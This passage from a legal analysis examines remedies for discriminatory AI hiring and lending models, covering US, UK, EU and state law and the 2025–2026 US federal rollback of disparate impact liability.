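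The employer might even save money by keeping the model and paying individual claims. The retrained model would give it three fewer good performers in 300 hires. If each is worth $10,000 a year, switching would cost $30,000 a year, as much as ten claims of $3,000. Compensating all 360 women who would otherwise have passed would cost $1.08 million. The employer's reason to change the model therefore depends on whether someone can sue for the whole group, or persuade a judge or regulator to stop its use.

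### What one claimant can get

Under Title VII, an American judge can order an employer to stop using an unlawful practice, hire the claimant and pay lost wages. Congress allowed punitive damages and damages for distress only for intentional discrimination, so lawyers have less to gain from a disparate impact claim. A claimant who has found another job and doesn't plan to reapply may also lack standing to seek an order about future applicants.

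In the UK, an employment tribunal can declare that an employer discriminated, award compensation and recommend changes. If the employer did not intend to discriminate, the tribunal must consider a declaration or recommendation before it awards any money. Parliament removed tribunals' power to recommend changes that would help other people in 2015, so they can now only recommend changes that reduce the effect on the claimant.

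Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats, lost access to the app after failing its facial recognition checks. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission helped fund his claim. Uber paid him in a 2024 settlement but continued to use the checks.

EU law requires sanctions for discrimination to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. In *Feryn* (2008), a Belgian equality body sued a company whose director had said publicly that it would not hire immigrants. The Court of Justice held that this could be direct discrimination even though the equality body had not identified a victim. It suggested that a national court might publicise its finding, order the employer to stop or award damages to the body that sued. An order to stop or damages to an equality body would give the invented employer a stronger reason to replace its model than a payment to one woman would, but each country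 decides which remedies its courts can use.

### Groups, equality bodies and regulators

| Who acts | What they can obtain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A rejected applicant | Compensation, sometimes a job or an order to stop the practice | The award may be too small to change the employer's behaviour |
| A class, union or association | Compensation for many people, or an order covering future applicants | Class certification in the US; national rules on who may sue in Europe |
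| A European or UK equality body | An opinion, a binding decision or support for a lawsuit, depending on the country | Small budgets and limited powers |
| A data protection authority | Fines and orders to change or stop the processing of personal data | It must find a breach of data protection law |
| An AI Act authority | Correction or withdrawal of the system, and fines | Most duties for hiring systems start in December 2027 |
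| A US federal agency | A lawsuit, or a settlement with monitoring | The government has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact |
| A US state attorney general or civil rights agency | Penalties, compensation and changes to the practice | State laws differ |

Regulators have imposed some of the strongest remedies. The Federal Trade Commission's settlement with Rite Aid banned the company from using face recognition for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. In 2021, Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million and ordered it to prevent discriminatory use of its rider ratings. The two agencies did not have to prove indirect discrimination, but they could not compensate the people affected.

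A court that orders an employer to withdraw a model should also consider what will replace it. If the employer goes back to relying on managers who prefer men, women may be no better off. An order to reduce the gap between groups and report the results, as in Meta's housing settlement, is a better remedy, provided someone keeps checking the results.

### When the developer is liable

The deployer is the obvious defendant because it decides whom to hire. But an order against one deployer leaves the developer free to sell the same model to others. Some pymetrics models were used by more than one company, so a remedy against the developer could protect more applicants.

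In the United States, a developer can be liable under Title VII if it acts as an employer's agent, a theory the judge accepted in *Mobley v. Workday*. The UK's *Equality Act 2010* makes it unlawful to knowingly help someone else discriminate. A developer that never tests its model by sex may be less exposed under this rule than one that tests it and finds a gap. Once a customer or applicant has sent the developer evidence of a disadvantage, it is harder for the developer to claim it didn't know.

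Product liability law does little to fill this gap. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but only for harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data. Under its preamble, discrimination alone is not enough to create liability. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. A deployer that has to pay compensation may be able to recover the money from its supplier if their contract allows it, so employers have good reason to negotiate such a term before they buy a model.

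### The federal retreat in the United States

In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Banks and colleagues report that he also told agencies to reconsider pending cases and existing consent decrees, which are court-supervised settlements. The EEOC stopped investigating complaints based solely on disparate impact on 30 September 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*.

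In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The Supreme Court had held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot enforce Title VI's disparate impact rules, so only federal agencies could. Once an agency drops its rule, nobody can bring a disparate impact claim under it. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* explains that officials can still treat unequal results as evidence of intent.

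Other departments followed in 2026. The Transportation Department announced its change in June (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department announced its own in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes the health department's version. If a federally funded hospital used a program like the one that underestimated Black patients' needs, the health department would now need evidence of intentional discrimination before it could act under Title VI.

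In a final rule of April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from the rules it writes for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rules had recognised this test, modelled on *Griggs*, since 1977. The new text covers proxies only if someone "designed or applied" them with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people because of a protected characteristic. It would not cover a lender whose model learned a proxy for race by accident.

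The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), another nonprofit and two fair-lending consultancies sued in May. NFHA's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that Congress modelled the statute on *Griggs* and rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited it to intentional discrimination. The Bureau replies that the statute's words are best read as covering only intentional discrimination, so the Bureau need not consider the statute's purpose. The consultancies, which help lenders find less discriminatory models, say they have already lost work.

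That loss could help them with standing, the requirement to show that the rule injures them. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says this is the most common obstacle for organisations that sue. A consultancy that has lost customers has a more concrete injury than a nonprofit whose work has become harder.

The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. It predicts that the losing side will appeal and that the Supreme Court may well side with the Bureau. Two other organisations filed a second challenge in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Meanwhile, mortgage applicants can still rely on the Fair Housing Act, which also covers home loans, but people refused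 a credit card have no such alternative.

### The opinions of June 2026

The Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law, issued its opinion on Title VII on 9 June. Three days later, it concluded in another opinion that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not create disparate impact liability. The Title VII opinion relies on a different argument because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

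The argument is strongest for an employer that is unsure whether it has broken the law. Suppose a company learns that its test passes 30% of white applicants and 21% of Black applicants. It thinks the test is justified, but proving this could take years and cost more than a few bad hires would. Its safest option is to adjust the results until the gap closes, even if this means turning people away because of their race. The government could not order the company to do this, so the Office argues that the government cannot achieve the same result by threatening liability. The Office also argues that nearly every hiring process creates this pressure because it disadvantages some group.

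The Office would resolve the conflict by treating unequal effects as a way to detect hidden intent. It would impose liability only when a practice suggests a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It would also make three corrections to the EEOC's approach, which the table applies to the invented case.

| Correction | Effect on the women's claim |
|---|---|
| A practice need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and tests are presumptively job-related | The employer might succeed with its 65% figure, although this doesn't show that the model improved hiring |
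| Claimants must plausibly allege, and later prove, that a specific practice caused the disparity | The women could rely on the model's pass rates; an applicant who knows only that she was rejected might lose before discovery |
| An alternative must serve the employer just as well, including on cost | The retrained model's 64% would not be enough, and any reasonable dispute about its performance would favour the employer |

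Together, the corrections would exclude most claims about learned proxies. A search for hidden intent will rarely succeed if a model formed the proxy in training and nobody noticed. The women would have a better case if they found a version with the same 65% success rate and cost but a smaller gap, and the employer refused to use it. The Office accepts that such a refusal can support an inference of discrimination.

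Its criticism of the federal guidelines on selection tests is also somewhat persuasive. It counts 34 items of documentation that the guidelines call essential for a study linking test scores to job performance, which a small employer could reasonably find daunting. But Congress could simplify the paperwork without dropping the requirement to show that a test works.

### Louisiana v. Callais and the replies

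The Office takes much of its method from *Louisiana v. Callais*, which the Supreme Court decided in April 2026. The case concerned section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which Congress had amended in 1982 to let voters challenge discriminatory results without proving discriminatory purpose. After lower courts found that a map with one majority-Black district probably diluted Black votes, Louisiana drew a new map with two. Other voters challenged the new map and won.

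The Court read section 2 as imposing liability only when the circumstances support "a strong inference that intentional discrimination occurred". Claimants must also show that another map would achieve the state's legitimate aims just as well. The Office argues that Title VII must be read the same way, because both statutes refer to effects and could lead people to make decisions based on race.

Title VII's wording makes it difficult to presume that tests are job-related. An employer must "demonstrate" that its practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and Congress defined "demonstrate" to include the burden of persuading the court. The presumption would shift much of that burden back to the claimant. The Office relies on the principle that courts should prefer a reading that avoids constitutional problems, but that principle applies only if the statute's words reasonably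 allow that reading.

*Griggs* is another obstacle to the Office's position, because Duke Power lost without any finding of discriminatory purpose. The Office answers that the company's history created a serious risk of intentional discrimination. That is true, but the Court did not give it as a reason for its decision.

An employer can also respond to a disparity without preferring anyone because of race, by dropping a useless test or adopting a model that applies better criteria to everyone. The remedy proposed in *Callais*, a district drawn to have a Black majority, involves race more directly than replacing a hiring model does. But the employer still has to look at results by race to know that it needs a new model, and after *Ricci* it cannot be sure that courts will accept this. Banks and colleagues consider the Supreme Court's hostility to such attention to race a longer-term threat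 to disparate impact than the Trump administration, because it will outlast any president.

The constitutional argument is weaker for the women in the invented case, because courts apply their strictest review to racial classifications and a less demanding standard to classifications by sex. The Office expressly leaves age discrimination aside because age does not receive special constitutional protection.

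### What remains of federal law

The opinion does not change Title VII or the Supreme Court's decisions on it. It binds only the EEOC, which requested it, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains. Employers can still be liable for disparate impact, although Crowell & Moring expects employers to use the Office's arguments in court (*DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). A trial judge who finds those arguments persuasive must still follow *Griggs* until the Supreme Court overrules it.

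Private claimants must now gather evidence that the EEOC might once have gathered for them, because its investigators will not do so for a claim based only on effects. Claimants still have to file a complaint with the agency before they can sue. The EEOC receives more than 88,000 complaints a year, according to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026). In July, its commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual workforce reports that have helped it choose what to investigate.

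The federal personnel office removed the selection guidelines, which include the four-fifths rule, for government hiring in July 2026 (Miller and McDonald, 2026, *Trump admin's push to scrap DEI in federal government takes landmark step*). The EEOC has also proposed withdrawing its guidelines and has sent the proposal to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). Its guidelines for private employers remain in place until a final withdrawal takes effect. In October, the agency also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants for criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

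The housing rule's removal is also only a proposal. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development, HUD (2026), proposed to delete its disparate impact regulations and leave the question to the courts. In August, HUD (2026) reopened the proposal for comments and added its Title VI rules to it. If HUD deletes the regulations, the Supreme Court's *Inclusive Communities* decision will still allow disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but tenants will lose the settled steps for proving them. According to Orrick (2026), a law firm, a group of state attorneys general argued that the change would confuse housing providers and increase the burden on state agencies.

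Those agencies already have many complaints to handle. People filed more than 32,000 housing discrimination complaints in 2024, and 54.6% of them concerned disability (Smith, 2026, *NFHA strongly condemns HUD’s rollback of rights for disabled residents*).

### State laws

Several states have kept or extended liability for effects, and some of their laws mention proxies directly.

| State | Main provision |
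|---|---|
| California | Employment rules in force since October 2025 cover automated decisions, define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one, and require employers to keep records for four years |
| Illinois | Since January 2026, employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group |
| New Jersey | Rules adopted in December 2025 set out disparate impact claims in employment, housing, lending and other areas |
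| New York | A December 2025 amendment wrote disparate impact into the state's employment discrimination law |
| Colorado | A 2024 statute required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, but legislators postponed it to June 2026 while they considered a narrower replacement |

The Illinois ban on zip codes is easy to understand, but a model can use shopping habits or commuting distance instead. The ban on discriminatory effects is more useful against learned proxies, because a claimant can rely on the results. If the employer has since retrained its model, California's four-year record-keeping rule could help the women, provided the employer kept the records from January.

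Lending laws are changing too. AFSA's *September White Paper* (2026), from a trade association of lenders, reports that Illinois and New Jersey have preserved or strengthened disparate impact rules, while an attempt in Delaware stalled. New York has reminded lenders that its own law still applies. By contrast, Texas's AI statute, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI systems with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that a disparate impact alone does not prove intent, according to the National Law Review.

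A duty to publish results can achieve little without enforcement, as New York City's experience shows. Since July 2023, employers there have had to publish annual audits of automated hiring tools, including selection ratios by sex and race. The law sets no minimum ratio. The state comptroller's auditors reviewed 32 companies that the city had checked and found 17 possible violations, where the city had found one.

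The federal government has tried to restrain the states. In Executive Order 14281, Trump told federal officials to consider whether federal law overrides state protections against disparate impact. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and criticised Colorado's law by name. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade a court. Title VII makes that harder because it preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something it forbids. Federal lawyers could argue that state laws imposing liability for effects do this by pushing employers towards racial preferences.

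The federal government can also apply pressure through funding. HUD pays state agencies to handle housing complaints, and a group of states alleged that its new guidance barred those agencies from pursuing disparate impact claims even where state law allows them, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *States Drop Suit Over HUD's Fair Housing Funding Changes* reports that sixteen states and the District of Columbia have agreed to drop a lawsuit over HUD's fair housing funding. That case will therefore not settle whether HUD can impose such a condition. *Judge blocks HUD overhaul of fair housing grants* (Williams, 2026) reports that in August a judge blocked HUD's overhaul of a long-standing fair housing grant programme because the department had failed to justify it.

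Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in employment, housing, lending, education and health care (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). An applicant's protection therefore increasingly depends on which state they are in. If the hypothetical employer used the same model in Illinois and Texas, a woman in Illinois could bring a state claim based on the model's effects, while a woman in Texas would need evidence of intent under the state's AI law or have to rely on Title VII.

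### Gaps in Europe and the United Kingdom

European governments have kept their laws against indirect discrimination, but these have gaps. In 2008 the European Commission proposed extending protection against discrimination based on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation beyond work, to areas such as housing and services. The change needs unanimous agreement, which governments had not reached by 2025. The directive on sex discrimination in goods and services excludes education and the content of advertising. National laws fill some of these gaps, so a disabled tenant's claim over the same screening model may succeed in one country and fail in another.

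Some groups have no protection even at work. For example, neither the EU directives nor the UK Act treats poverty as a protected characteristic. If a model rejected applicants because they were poor, they would have to show that it also disadvantaged a protected group, such as an ethnic minority. Applicants outside that group might receive nothing.

In May 2024, the EU adopted two directives on standards for equality bodies, which governments had to implement by June 2026. They require each body to be independent, have the resources it needs and be able to investigate complaints. Each body must also have the right to submit observations to a court and at least one of these powers: to sue on a victim's behalf, to support a victim's case or to sue in its own name.

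The directives still let a government limit its equality body to non-binding opinions, so Meta could dispute another decision like the French one without having to change its software. A body with the power to sue in its own name could take the company to court, but it would need specialists who can test a model and enough money for a long case, and the directives set no minimum budget.

Authorities under the EU's AI Act will have stronger powers over AI systems. They can require a developer to correct a system or withdraw it from the market, and breaches of the main duties for high-risk systems can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A rejected applicant may complain to the authority, but she would still need to bring a discrimination claim to get compensation.

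In Britain, the Equality and Human Rights Commission can support individual claims, investigate organisations it suspects of discrimination and require them to prepare an action plan. Its annual budget fell from about £70 million when it opened in 2007 to about £17 million in the early 2020s, so it can afford to investigate only a few employers' models.

The Commission and claimants can also enforce the public sector equality duty, under which the police in *Bridges* should have checked their software for bias. The duty also covers private companies when they carry out public functions. An individual cannot claim damages for a breach, but a court can declare the authority's decision unlawful or quash it. The authority may then carry out the missing assessment and adopt the same model again.
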